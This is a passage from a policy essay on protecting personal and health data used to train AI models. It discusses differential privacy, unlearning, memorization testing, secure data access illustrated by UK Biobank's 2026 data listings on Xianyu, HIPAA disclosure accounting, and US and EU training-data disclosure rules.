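Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. If ε is 0, no record makes a difference, so the model learns nothing. As ε grows, the guarantee weakens. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting each example's effect on the weights at every training step and then adding random noise.

VaultGemma, which Google published in September 2025, appears to be the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Its ε is at most 2, so, leaving δ aside, examining the model can raise the odds that a passage was in the training data by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance could be justified in raising that to at most about 7%. Google found no detectable memorization in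 the standard 50-token test. However, training this way made the model less useful, and Google described it as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If the woman's story appears in three sequences, the bound for all three together is roughly e^6, or about 400, and the 1% suspicion could rise to 80%. To protect people, a developer would have to group the text by person, which is possible for user accounts but not for people mentioned on web pages. Noise also hides information that appears in only a few records, so a medical model trained this way would learn least about rare diseases.

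Differential privacy comes closest to making the BAA's duty to destroy data unnecessary for the model, because the vendor can prove in advance that the model retains little of any one record. The vendor would still have to destroy the records themselves.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if the developer had never trained it on certain data. It takes far less computing than retraining, and in principle it would let a developer act on refusals made after training, but results so far are poor. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided serious leaks in a membership test, and the models became less useful, especially after repeated unlearning requests.

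Removed information can also come back. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful left, on average, 21% of the targeted information in place. When they compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, as many people do to run models on cheaper computers, the figure rose to 83%. The same year, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts. A vendor that relied on such methods could not honestly certify under a BAA that it had destroyed the data, because someone else might recover them.

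Retraining from scratch without the data removes its influence. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million hours of computing on high-end chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $14 million, before salaries and failed runs. No company will pay this for one objector, though it can leave out many objectors' data at once when it trains its next model. Retraining satisfies the BAA's duty only if the vendor also destroys the old model and every copy of it. That is impossible once the vendor has published the weights, because a regulator can't order thousands of strangers to delete the copies they downloaded.

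### A check before release

No remedy for a finished model is both cheap and reliable, so it makes sense to test the model before release. Health systems already check results that leave a secure environment. A checker there can read every number in a table, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might write.

Testers can check only a sample of the training data. Suppose a corpus contains a billion passages about private people, and testers pick 10,000 at random, try to extract each one, and get none. They can then be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the passages are extractable, but that could still be nearly 300,000 passages. The result also holds only for the extraction methods they tried. As Cooper and colleagues stress, a failure to extract a passage is no evidence that the model did not memorize it. Failing to extract any passages therefore cannot prove that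 a model meets the EDPB's standard for every person.

A check can still catch careless training, as the 1,000-patient model shows. Expert Determination is a better precedent than inspecting tables, because it tolerates a small risk and takes the recipients into account. For a general model, a developer could plant canaries in the corpus before training, and an independent tester could try to recover them along with a sample of sensitive passages. The tester would have the same access as the model's users, and would run the same attempts on comparable text from outside the corpus to avoid mistaking good guesses for leaks. An open-weight model should face the hardest test, since its users can remove safeguards and its developer cannot withdraw it. The regulator would have to set the failure rate that blocks a release and repeat the test as extraction methods improve.

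### What to test for each source

For public web pages, the tester should concentrate on patient forums and passages people have asked to have removed, and should also test text that other sites have quoted. A leak matters most when the author has since deleted the page, because the model may then be the easiest place to find the text.

The owner of a licensed archive is well placed to help test the model, since it has the exact text. It can also supply, for comparison, articles published after the model's training ended. The license should require this test before release and specify what happens to the model if it fails.

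Conversations with AI products need the strictest check. Developers may use them late in training, when a small set of examples can pass through the model several times, as happened at Yale. Because the company can group conversations by account, it could apply differential privacy to each user's whole history when it fine-tunes. If it will not accept the resulting loss of quality, it should at least plant canaries among the conversations and publish the results.

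Paid contributors' examples go through similar training, so a developer should test whether the model still holds the personal stories contributors were asked to write. The NIH rule best suits brokered data. If a broker cannot show that people agreed to the sale of their records, a developer should have to treat a model trained on those records as a derivative, and neither publish it nor keep it after the license ends.

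## Letting others use data without handing over copies

A license can require a developer to delete an archive when the term ends, but the owner can't realistically inspect every disk in the developer's data centers. Hospitals and research charities have the same problem when they share records, so they vary the form of access with the sensitivity of the data. Anyone may download the least sensitive files, but researchers who need the most sensitive ones have to log in to the holder's computers and leave the records there.

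### Four levels of access

Under open release, anyone can get the data without giving a name or making any promises. Vermont's file of emergency visits and the Australian Medicare file were both released this way. Open release helps science most because anyone can check anyone else's work, but the data holder never learns who has copies and cannot take them back.

The next level adds a data use agreement. HIPAA requires one for sharing a "limited data set," which falls between full PHI and de-identified data. The hospital removes 16 types of direct identifier, such as names, phone numbers and record numbers, but may keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. It may share the result for research, public health or health care operations without approval from the patients or a review board. Besides the usual limits on purpose, sharing and re-identification, the agreement requires the recipient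 to keep the data safe, report any misuse, hold its contractors to the same terms, and not contact the patients.

In the invented note about the bus driver with epilepsy, the hospital would delete the names of both sisters, the record number and the phone number. It could keep the dates "March 3" and "March 12" and the ZIP code "05641". A researcher could see that she reached the clinic nine days after the seizure, which the Safe Harbor version conceals. Someone who knows her town could also recognize her more easily, and her main protection is the recipient's promise not to try to identify her.

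With vetted access, the holder also checks the person requesting the data. PhysioNet, the MIT-run site that distributes the MIMIC-IV hospital records, verifies an applicant's identity and requires a course on research ethics and privacy. It then allows downloads under an agreement that bars sharing the records with third parties. In 2023 it warned users that sending the records to an online service such as ChatGPT would break that agreement. PhysioNet relies on users to comply because it cannot see what they do with their copies.

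A secure processing environment lets researchers analyze data without receiving a copy, and a checker searches the results they want to take out for anything that describes one person. A table cell that counts a single pregnant bus driver with epilepsy in a small town would fail this check. OpenSAFELY, an English platform for GP records, is stricter. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records without letting the researchers see individual rows.

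### A European permit, step by step

The European Health Data Space will make the strictest level the standard one for identifiable records. Each member state must set up a health data access body, which will handle a request as follows:

1. The applicant describes the project, the data, the safeguards, and the software and computing power it needs. If it wants coded records, it must explain why anonymous ones would not do.
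2. The access body decides within three months of receiving a complete application, or six if it extends the deadline.
3. Hospitals and other holders then have three months to deliver the data to the access body, which can allow them three more.
4. The access body normally has two months to put the data into a secure processing environment.
5. The people named in the permit work there under their own logins, for up to ten years, and the access body can extend the permit once.
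6. The access body reviews whatever they want to download and releases only data that are not personal. The user must publish the results within 18 months of finishing.

These deadlines total eight to fourteen months from a complete application to first access to the data, a long wait for a developer that replaces its models every few months.

The permitted purposes include health research, teaching, improving care and, for public bodies, policy and official statistics. Research expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Users may not use the data to make decisions that harm the people described, to set insurance or loan terms, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. A company that wanted clinical notes to train a general-purpose chatbot would probably not meet the purpose requirement, because its research has to relate to health or care. Even a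 medical model could leave the environment only if the access body accepted that its weights contained no personal data.

Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those on genomic data from March 2031. The European Commission has until March 2027 to settle the technical requirements for the environments, so nobody yet knows how strictly the access bodies will check. Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that health systems have put most of their effort into reviewing applications and too little into watching what happens afterwards. The research charity UK Biobank ran into this problem in April 2026.

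### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank holds its volunteers' health records, scans and genomes. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it vetted them, signed a contract called a Material Transfer Agreement with their institutions, and let them download coded data for a three-year project. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data. UK Biobank launched an online Research Analysis Platform in 2021, mainly because its petabytes of genome data were impractical to send out. In 2024 it made the platform the normal route to all its data and blocked researchers from downloading the files it supplied.

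Researchers still needed to export their findings, so the platform let them download any file they had made themselves. Nobody checked whether these files were tables of results or copies of the volunteers' records. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an Oversight Committee report on the consequences. The report is candid, but it is more an internal inquiry than an independent one, because all five committee members already held posts on the charity's boards or committees and its general counsel was the secretary.

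On April 14, 2026, a researcher who asked for anonymity told UK Biobank by email that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer volunteers' records.

One seller advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a registered colleague's login. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed codes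 from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led from Shanghai.

UK Biobank gives each project its own set of codes for the same volunteers, so staff could trace a screenshot. Staff believe that in all three cases someone altered the files before exporting them, which let the files pass as a researcher's own work. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed every listing, and without the email it might never have known about them. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee warns that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little chance to verify them.

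On April 23, as a minister told Parliament about the sale, UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request. Analyses stopped partway, and 28,582 researchers received an email saying that the platform would probably reopen in early May. But Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, planned a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, then manual checks of a limited number of files, and automated checks by early 2027. In mid-November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, reported that an outside firm had confirmed the platform's security but that the charity was still waiting for official approval to reopen.

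### The missing check

British data holders often use a framework called the Five Safes, which covers the data, the projects, the people, the settings and the outputs. The UK government also adopted it in July, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The Oversight Committee says UK Biobank's download model followed the framework too. But the "safe setting" was a contract about security at the researcher's own institution, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed publications. The framework is therefore flexible enough to cover both secure facilities and contractual promises.

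The committee estimates that checking outputs manually at UK Biobank's scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, which is why the charity was already buying an automated system. It had also agreed in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place. It therefore knew that the checks mattered but kept releasing files without them. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published by the campaign group medConfidential in March, a few weeks before the listings came to light, had pointed out that the platform seemed to have no output checking.

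Closing the platform also did nothing about older copies. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Journals commonly ask researchers to post their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally uploaded volunteers' records along with it to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of Oxford, a co-author of the 2019 re-identification estimate, says that UK Biobank data have leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". That count is rough, but the committee describes GitHub postings as a recurring problem. Others may have copied a posting before the charity got it removed.

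### What the volunteers risk and what they did

UK Biobank says that in 14 years it has not learned of anyone re-identifying a participant without that person's active cooperation. It removes names, birth dates, hospital names, rare occupations and free text, and blurs the faces in brain scans. It normally gives a participant's location only on request, and only to the nearest kilometer. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher who uses the data, says that researchers cannot identify individuals. John Danesh, who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, says nobody is known to have been re-identified because of the listings.

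Rocher answers with a test by The Guardian, which found that two data points could be enough to pick out a volunteer in leaked data. The volunteer had cooperated, so the test did not breach anyone's privacy. But a former husband or a colleague might already know the same two facts, so the result is still relevant to other volunteers. The charity's clean record is also weak evidence, because a charity that missed 160 listings would probably not notice a quiet search for one person. The committee calls for outside research on the risk of re-identification because the existing work lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour".

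Few volunteers withdrew. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 people it could still contact, by email from April 28 and by letter from May 1. By May 22 it had received 276 withdrawal requests, or about one for every 1,540 people. It had confirmed 158 of them, mostly from people who wanted no further use of their data. Nine people had changed their minds, and 109 were undecided or had not replied. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 confirmed withdrawals.

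Judging by these numbers, most volunteers seem to still support the research, though people who gave blood samples and hours of their time to a study are more committed than the average patient. Some may not have read the email. Many of those who complained were angry that they learned of the sale from the news, and the committee agrees that the charity took too long to write to them. Withdrawing now offers limited protection because it doesn't delete files that people have already copied from GitHub.

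### A plan for AI training datasets

In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a report on a public repository of health records for training AI. The records would be de-identified or synthetic (artificially generated). *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets*, which HHS commissioned from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reviews 34 sources and proposes two tiers of access. Anyone could use low-risk data, such as aggregated statistics. To use de-identified but sensitive data, such as data on rare diseases or from a named facility, people would have to apply, pass a review and sign a data use agreement. The report does not represent HHS policy.

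Besides the usual terms, the agreement would limit how long users keep the data. Users in both tiers would first take training in responsible data use. NORC acknowledges that open access leaves nobody tracking who uses the data or why, and that controlled access relies on honest reporting and may shut out small institutions without the right credentials. The same team's companion document, *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026), adds access logs that auditors can inspect and an annual public compliance report. Institutions that contribute records would have to explain how they told patients about AI training.

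The most important choice is whether users may download sensitive data or must work in a secure environment, and NORC leaves it to whoever runs the repository. UK Biobank's experience is a strong argument against downloads. It had vetted its researchers, trained them and bound them by contract, and it still cannot account for the copies at about 700 institutions. NORC's terms also do not mention models trained on the data, so a user could delete every record on time and keep distributing a model that had memorized some of them.

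### Training where the data are

The obvious alternative is to train the model where the data is held. Foresight was trained this way in NHS England's environment, but its 10 billion events are about one forty-fifth of the text that Open-1B, a small model, learned from. Training Llama 3.1 70B took Meta 7 million hours of chip time, which would occupy a secure environment with 1,000 high-end chips for nearly ten months. Few health data holders have anywhere near that many chips. Thomas says that even the image models in her field can take months to develop and run, which is not feasible on UK Biobank's platform. She has an interest in keeping the exemption that lets imaging researchers work elsewhere, and she objects to losing it.

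Fine-tuning needs far less computing than training a model from scratch. A developer could train a model on other text in its own data center, bring it into the environment, and fine-tune it there on the sensitive collection. The operator would then have to inspect what comes in as well as what goes out, which the Oversight Committee also wants UK Biobank to do. The developer would have to put its model weights on someone else's computers, and the leading companies guard their weights closely.

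It may be easier to keep the sensitive data in a section of the developer's own cluster and have an outside operator, appointed by a licensor or regulator, control what leaves that section. A leading developer's cluster already restricts and logs access, but the company that wants the data also decides what leaves. Developers would dislike having an outsider on site, though they already let auditors in for other purposes.

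The output is harder to check, because a checker cannot read through a model the way they can read a table of results. The Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records into reproducing them. The operator could test the model for memorized passages before releasing it, though such tests miss some. Or it could keep the model inside and release only checked answers, which works for a research team with a few hundred questions but not for a product that answers millions of people a day.

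### Access to each source

Licensed archives suit this approach best, because one owner holds the text and can refuse to send copies. HathiTrust, a library partnership with over 17 million digitized volumes, many still in copyright, offers a precedent. Its research center lets scholars analyze the books on a virtual computer that loses its internet connection when they open the text, and staff review the results before release. A newspaper could offer developers similar access for fine-tuning, and would have a commercial reason to do so, since a developer without a copy cannot quietly reuse the archive for its next model. A developer that needs the whole archive for its main training run will insist on a copy. The owner could then change a few harmless details in each licensee's version and use them to trace a leak, as UK Biobank did.

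Companies already keep users' conversations on their own systems, so the main gain would be an outside check on what staff can take out and which models they train. The approach would also help companies share conversations with researchers. If Anthropic had let approved researchers read its redacted interviews with scientists in a secure environment without web access, they could have studied the text but not run the AI agent that identified some of the scientists.

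For paid contributors, an ordinary login would prevent accidents such as Scale AI leaving project documents open. A secure environment would stop further copying of brokered data, but a regulator should not accept it as a substitute for the permission that the broker never obtained.

No such arrangement can cover public web pages. Rocher says it is "too late already" for the volunteers' records that are online, and the same is true of the sister's forum post, because too many people have copies for anyone to call them back. A filtered corpus is also easy to pass on. UK Biobank's genomes were too big to send out, but the 450 billion tokens behind Open-1B come to roughly two terabytes of text, which fits on one portable drive.

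A forum can still protect what its members write from now on. It could put new posts behind a login, license them only for use in a secure environment, and keep a record of who analyzed them. But newly diagnosed patients would no longer find new posts by searching the web.

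## Recording where data came from

Since 2003, HIPAA has required American hospitals to track which outsiders receive patients' records and to tell patients who ask. Few patients ask, and the answer omits most of the places their records go. A forum that recorded who analyzed its posts would be keeping a similar record.

### The accounting of disclosures

Lawyers call this answer an accounting of disclosures. It covers certain disclosures made in the six years before the request, according to HHS's summary in the Federal Register (2011). For each one, the hospital gives the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the purpose. The hospital normally has 60 days to reply, and the first accounting in any 12 months is free.

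The hospital may leave some disclosures out of its accounting, including those made for treatment, payment and operations, those the patient authorized, and those of limited data sets. *Accounting of Disclosures Under HIPAA* (2011), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that many privacy advocates think the exception for treatment, payment and operations "swallows the rule".

Suppose the woman with epilepsy asks for her accounting. The hospital can leave out the chart it sent to her obstetrician for treatment and the recordings it sent to the note-taking company for operations. It must include any report her doctors made to a drug's manufacturer that the drug might have harmed the baby, and any study that obtained her chart under a waiver. But if the study covered 50 or more patients, the hospital may instead give her a list of all such studies, with a statement that her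 information "may or may not have been disclosed" for each. HIPAA therefore doesn't require the hospital to trace individuals in studies of 50 or more people, which is far fewer people than a training corpus might cover.

In 2011, OCR observed that some covered entities had received few requests for an accounting of disclosures, according to Mondaq's *A New HIPAA Accounting Rule on the Horizon*. OCR seems to have concluded that the accounting contained too little to interest patients. That may be right, but many patients probably don't know they can request one.

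### The access report

In 2009, Congress told HHS to drop the exception for treatment, payment and operations where a disclosure goes through an electronic health record, and to weigh patients' interests against the burden on hospitals. HHS responded in May 2011 by proposing an "access report" that went further than Congress asked. HealthBlawg's *HIPAA disclosure accounting rules NPRM revisited per the HITECH Act* (2011) explains that the report would have listed every time anyone opened the patient's record, including the hospital's own staff during routine care. Patients could have requested up to three years of these records, and the hospital would have had 30 days to produce them, including accesses by its business associates.

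HHS thought hospitals already had the information because HIPAA's Security Rule requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic PHI, and the resulting audit logs typically show who opened which chart and when. *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy*, a health lawyer's article in Bloomberg Law, called the proposal "fundamentally misguided", arguing that HHS had misread the Security Rule and underestimated the work. A hospital may run dozens of systems, each with its own log in a format meant for technicians. By 2018, HHS planned to withdraw the proposal and ask the public again how to carry out Congress's instruction.

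That dispute was about giving patients the logs. Hospitals still have to keep them, and a privacy officer can use them to check whether a clerk has been reading a neighbor's chart.

### Describing the data behind a prediction

A log records what happened to particular files, but a hospital choosing a tool that predicts sepsis needs to know what kind of patients the tool's training data came from. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to supply this information with their predictive tools. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

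The description has 31 items, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. The training data items cover which patients the developer included or excluded and how well they represent the people the tool will be used on. A hospital could learn from these items that a tool was trained on adults in three cities, but a patient could not find out whether her chart was used.

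On October 28, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification program, published a final rule that removes this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on December 28. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

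A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the descriptions mainly serve the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, a use that ONC's point about clinicians doesn't address. Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, but a small clinic has little bargaining power to demand them. Voluntary disclosure has been limited elsewhere. In 2024, Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products sold in Europe and found a median score of 29%, with training data among the main gaps.

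### Where the health records stop

None of these records is required for data that a hospital has de-identified, because such data are no longer PHI. If the hospital sells them to an analytics company, the sale does not appear in any patient's accounting, and the company can resell them without telling the hospital. Since 2021, California has required contracts for selling or licensing de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification and to let the buyer pass the data on only to parties bound by restrictions at least as strict. But nobody has to keep a list of the later buyers, so a hospital may not know who has a copy beyond the first buyer.

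### What AI developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. Developers must describe the public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data they used, and say how they respected rights holders' opt-outs.

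The template is detailed in some places and vague in others. Developers can report the amount of text as a range, and the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open-1B, trained on 450 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 20 times as much. For pages that a developer crawled itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that gets its pages from Common Crawl can instead name the archive as a public dataset, without listing any domains.

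California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small developers. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics in the law. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, roughly how much data the datasets contain, when the data was collected, and whether the datasets were bought or licensed. They must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information, but they don't have to say whose it is.

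The leading developers have published little under it. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists broad groups of data: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists similar groups. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, already gave much the same list in 2025. None of these documents shows whether a particular forum is in the corpus.

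xAI published its summary and also sued to block the law. Its lawsuit, filed in December 2025, called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like much else that companies must tell consumers, and that xAI has not identified one specific secret it would have to reveal.

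In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

xAI's trade-secret argument is weak against a rule that requires only a list of categories, which competitors publish anyway. It would be strong if developers had to publish their exact mixture of training data, since a rival could copy it. California says the summaries help people compare products, but OpenAI's summaries don't let anyone compare two OpenAI models. If the state required enough detail for useful comparisons, xAI's objection would become more serious.

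### Audits of public datasets

Outsiders have checked the public datasets that developers build on, though they can't check a closed corpus. The largest audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and lawyers. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On the popular hosting sites, over 70% had no license listed, and more than half of the listed licenses were wrong. The team cut the share without a license to about 30% by going back to the original papers and websites, so most of the missing terms existed but hadn't been copied along with the data.

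The group's later audit, in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licenses, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried noncommercial restrictions. A developer who reads only the dataset's license would often miss restrictions on the material inside it.

Popular datasets tend to have more complete descriptions. Yang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face. Every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. A complete description may still contain errors.

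### One post, step by step

Take the post that the woman with epilepsy wrote on the public epilepsy forum, and suppose the forum's terms forbid commercial reuse. A typical path into a model looks like this:

1. Common Crawl fetches the thread and stores the whole page with its address and the time. The terms are on another page, linked in the footer, which the crawler may never fetch.
2. A dataset builder's software extracts the main text and throws away menus and footers. The link to the terms is lost here. The usernames may go too, leaving her post and a dozen replies as a single document.
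3. The builder scores the document for quality and keeps it. FineWeb, the Hugging Face collection, still stores the page address and crawl date beside each document.
4. The builder deletes duplicates. If another site has copied the thread, the surviving copy may be that site's, with that site's address. A later request to remove everything from the forum would miss it.
5. A developer mixes this dataset with others. Some mixtures keep only the name of each document's parent collection, as the Pile, a well-known 2020 corpus, did. The license on the collection now stands in for the forum's terms.
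6. The developer turns the text into tokens and cuts it into sequences, as Open-1B's developers did. Unless someone keeps an index from sequences back to documents, the last trace of the origin is lost here.
7. Training adjusts the weights. At best, a tester can now get the model to repeat the post, which reveals the words and not where they came from.

The forum's terms were gone by the second step, but its address could have been kept until the sixth. An address, a date and a digital fingerprint take perhaps 200 bytes per page, so a log of all 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August archive would need about 430 gigabytes, roughly 0.1% of the size of the pages. A more likely reason to discard this record than its size is that it would help anyone who wanted to sue.

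A developer that keeps its training corpus intact can search it for passages that match a model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool, released in 2025, does this for its OLMo models, searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data within seconds. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have learned the same phrase elsewhere, but the user can read the document and see which collection it came from.

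### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that another model generated. In 2024, Hugging Face published Cosmopedia, 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and blog posts generated with Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Most of the prompts included an extract from a web page, to vary the topics. If one extract had been the woman's post, Mixtral might have generated a story about a pregnant driver who stops her medication. A reader could find the extract in the public files, which include the prompts, but the files have no field for the page's address. Mixtral may also have drawn on its own training corpus, which Mistral has not disclosed.

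AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data. The EU template also requires them to name the models that generated it. To find out whether her post had influenced the new model, the woman would still need the older model's records, which may belong to another company or no longer exist.

HIPAA deals with a similar gap through contracts that require a business associate to give the hospital whatever it needs for an accounting. Rules could likewise require a developer that buys or generates synthetic text to keep the model's name and version, the prompts and the addresses of any extracts, and to obtain the equivalent records from its supplier. That would cover material made for training but not the ordinary web pages that people write with a chatbot's help. The marketing company Ahrefs ran a detector on 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and judged that 74% contained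 some machine-written text. Detectors make mistakes, and many of those pages probably had only light editing. Still, a crawler can log such a page's address correctly and record nothing about where its contents came from.

### Which records could carry over

The audit log is the part of health data rules that transfers best to AI training data. Developers would need a restricted file of addresses, dates and terms to apply refusals, and that file could serve as the log if it also recorded which filters they applied. Crawler operators and dataset builders should each keep a log too, since the terms are often lost before a developer gets the text. Each log would also list the date, recipient and purpose of every transfer of the dataset, as HIPAA's accounting of disclosures does for a patient's record. The logs would not need to be public, as long as a regulator could inspect them. Legislators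 should not exempt ordinary business, however, because exempting "model development" would leave the log nearly empty.

The practice of describing training data could also carry over, provided the descriptions are written for the people who will use them. Patients seldom request accountings and clinicians seldom opened the source attributes, so few chatbot users are likely to study a data summary. A company choosing a model would study one, as would a regulator or an epilepsy charity. They need a separate description for each model that lists the main sources, their approximate shares, collection dates and licenses, and the share of text generated by other models.

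Registers of recipients work where someone controls access to the data. NHS England publishes a data uses register that lists which organizations receive its data and for what purpose. An archive owner that licenses articles could do the same. For a dataset that anyone can download anonymously, a register can only cover future downloads.

A summary by domain is a compromise between these, and people could easily expect too much of it. If a developer crawled all 40.2 million hosts in the August archive, and each counted as a domain, the top 10% would be about four million names. A busy epilepsy forum would probably be on the list, so its owner would learn that the developer had taken pages from it and could demand their removal. A member would learn less, because the list would not show whether the developer took her post or whether a filter later dropped it. Someone who uses a platform with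 millions of users would learn almost nothing from seeing its name on the list. If the forum were missing from the list, the member could not conclude that her post was missing from the corpus, since the forum might fall in the other 90% or another site might have quoted her.

A lookup service would answer her question better. She would submit the address or an exact passage, and the operator would check it against the log and the corpus and reply yes or no. Whoever runs a register of refusals could also run this service, so that she could object immediately. Nobody would have to publish the corpus or its list of sources, which weakens the trade-secret objection. The service would need limits, because a stranger could use it to confirm that somebody wrote a post she has since deleted. Requiring a long exact passage would stop most guessing.

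### Records for each source

For public web pages, the first priority is to save the link to a site's terms, which developers now lose during text extraction. Because many corpora start from Common Crawl and a few filtered versions of it, a change by a handful of dataset builders would reach most developers.

An archive owner can give each article or post its own number and require the developer to keep that number attached through filtering and mixing. The owner can then pass on a correction or deletion by number, without searching for near-copies. Newspapers already number their articles for their own systems.

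A full accounting to each individual looks practical only for conversations. The company knows which account each chat came from, so it could show users in their settings which of their chats it had used and for which models. This would give users more than HIPAA gives patients, because hospitals may leave such internal uses out of their accountings. The settings page would not inform other people whom users wrote about, such as friends.

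It is easy to record which paid contributor submitted a piece of work but hard to verify that the contributor wrote it. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarize medical abstracts had used a language model. A log that attributed such a summary to the worker would give the wrong origin, so contracts should let contributors use AI tools only if they disclose it. For brokered data, the record must identify the person the data came from as well as the buyer. For each batch, a developer should get the names of every earlier holder and the terms on which the first one collected it, and should reject any batch with a holder missing from the record.

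## Detecting violations and penalizing them

A developer that trains on brokered data with a gap in its record may never face consequences unless somebody finds out. Health regulators learn of violations mainly through complaints, organizations' reports of their own breaches, and audits. OCR, the office that enforces HIPAA, depends almost entirely on the first two.

### From a complaint to a fine

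Anyone may complain to OCR, normally within 180 days of learning of the problem. OCR closes the complaint at once if HIPAA does not cover the organization or the conduct would not break the rules. In many other cases it gives the organization technical assistance, which mostly means explaining the rule, and does not investigate. If OCR investigates, it can interview staff, demand documents and visit the site.

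An organization that broke the rules can usually end the case by fixing the problem. For willful neglect or wide-ranging failures, OCR typically offers a settlement. The organization pays a fraction of the possible penalty and, in most cases, follows a corrective plan that OCR monitors for one to three years. If the two sides cannot agree, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, and the organization has 90 days to request a hearing. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Fines* gives the 2026 range as $145 to $2,190,294 per violation, depending mainly on how much the organization was at fault and whether it corrected the problem.

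Enforcement can take years even in a simple case. In April 2019 a patient asked Gums Dental Care, a one-dentist practice in Maryland, for her own and her children's records. She complained to OCR in May, and OCR closed the case with technical assistance. She still had no records in August, so she complained again. OCR proposed a $70,000 penalty in March 2022, and the practice first tried to send the records two months later. It challenged the penalty before a judge and an appeals board, and lost both times. The penalty became final in October 2024, five and a half years after her first request.

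Most of the other cases begin with a breach report, because OCR opens a review of every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. Of the 730 reviews it opened in 2024, 665 began with a breach report. The other 65 came from news stories, repeated complaints and similar tips. OCR opened no audits that year, because it lacked the money, and issued no subpoenas.

### The odds of a payment

In 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights received 30,256 new complaints and resolved 28,228, some of them from earlier years:

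| How OCR resolved the complaint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed before any investigation | 17,466 | 62% |
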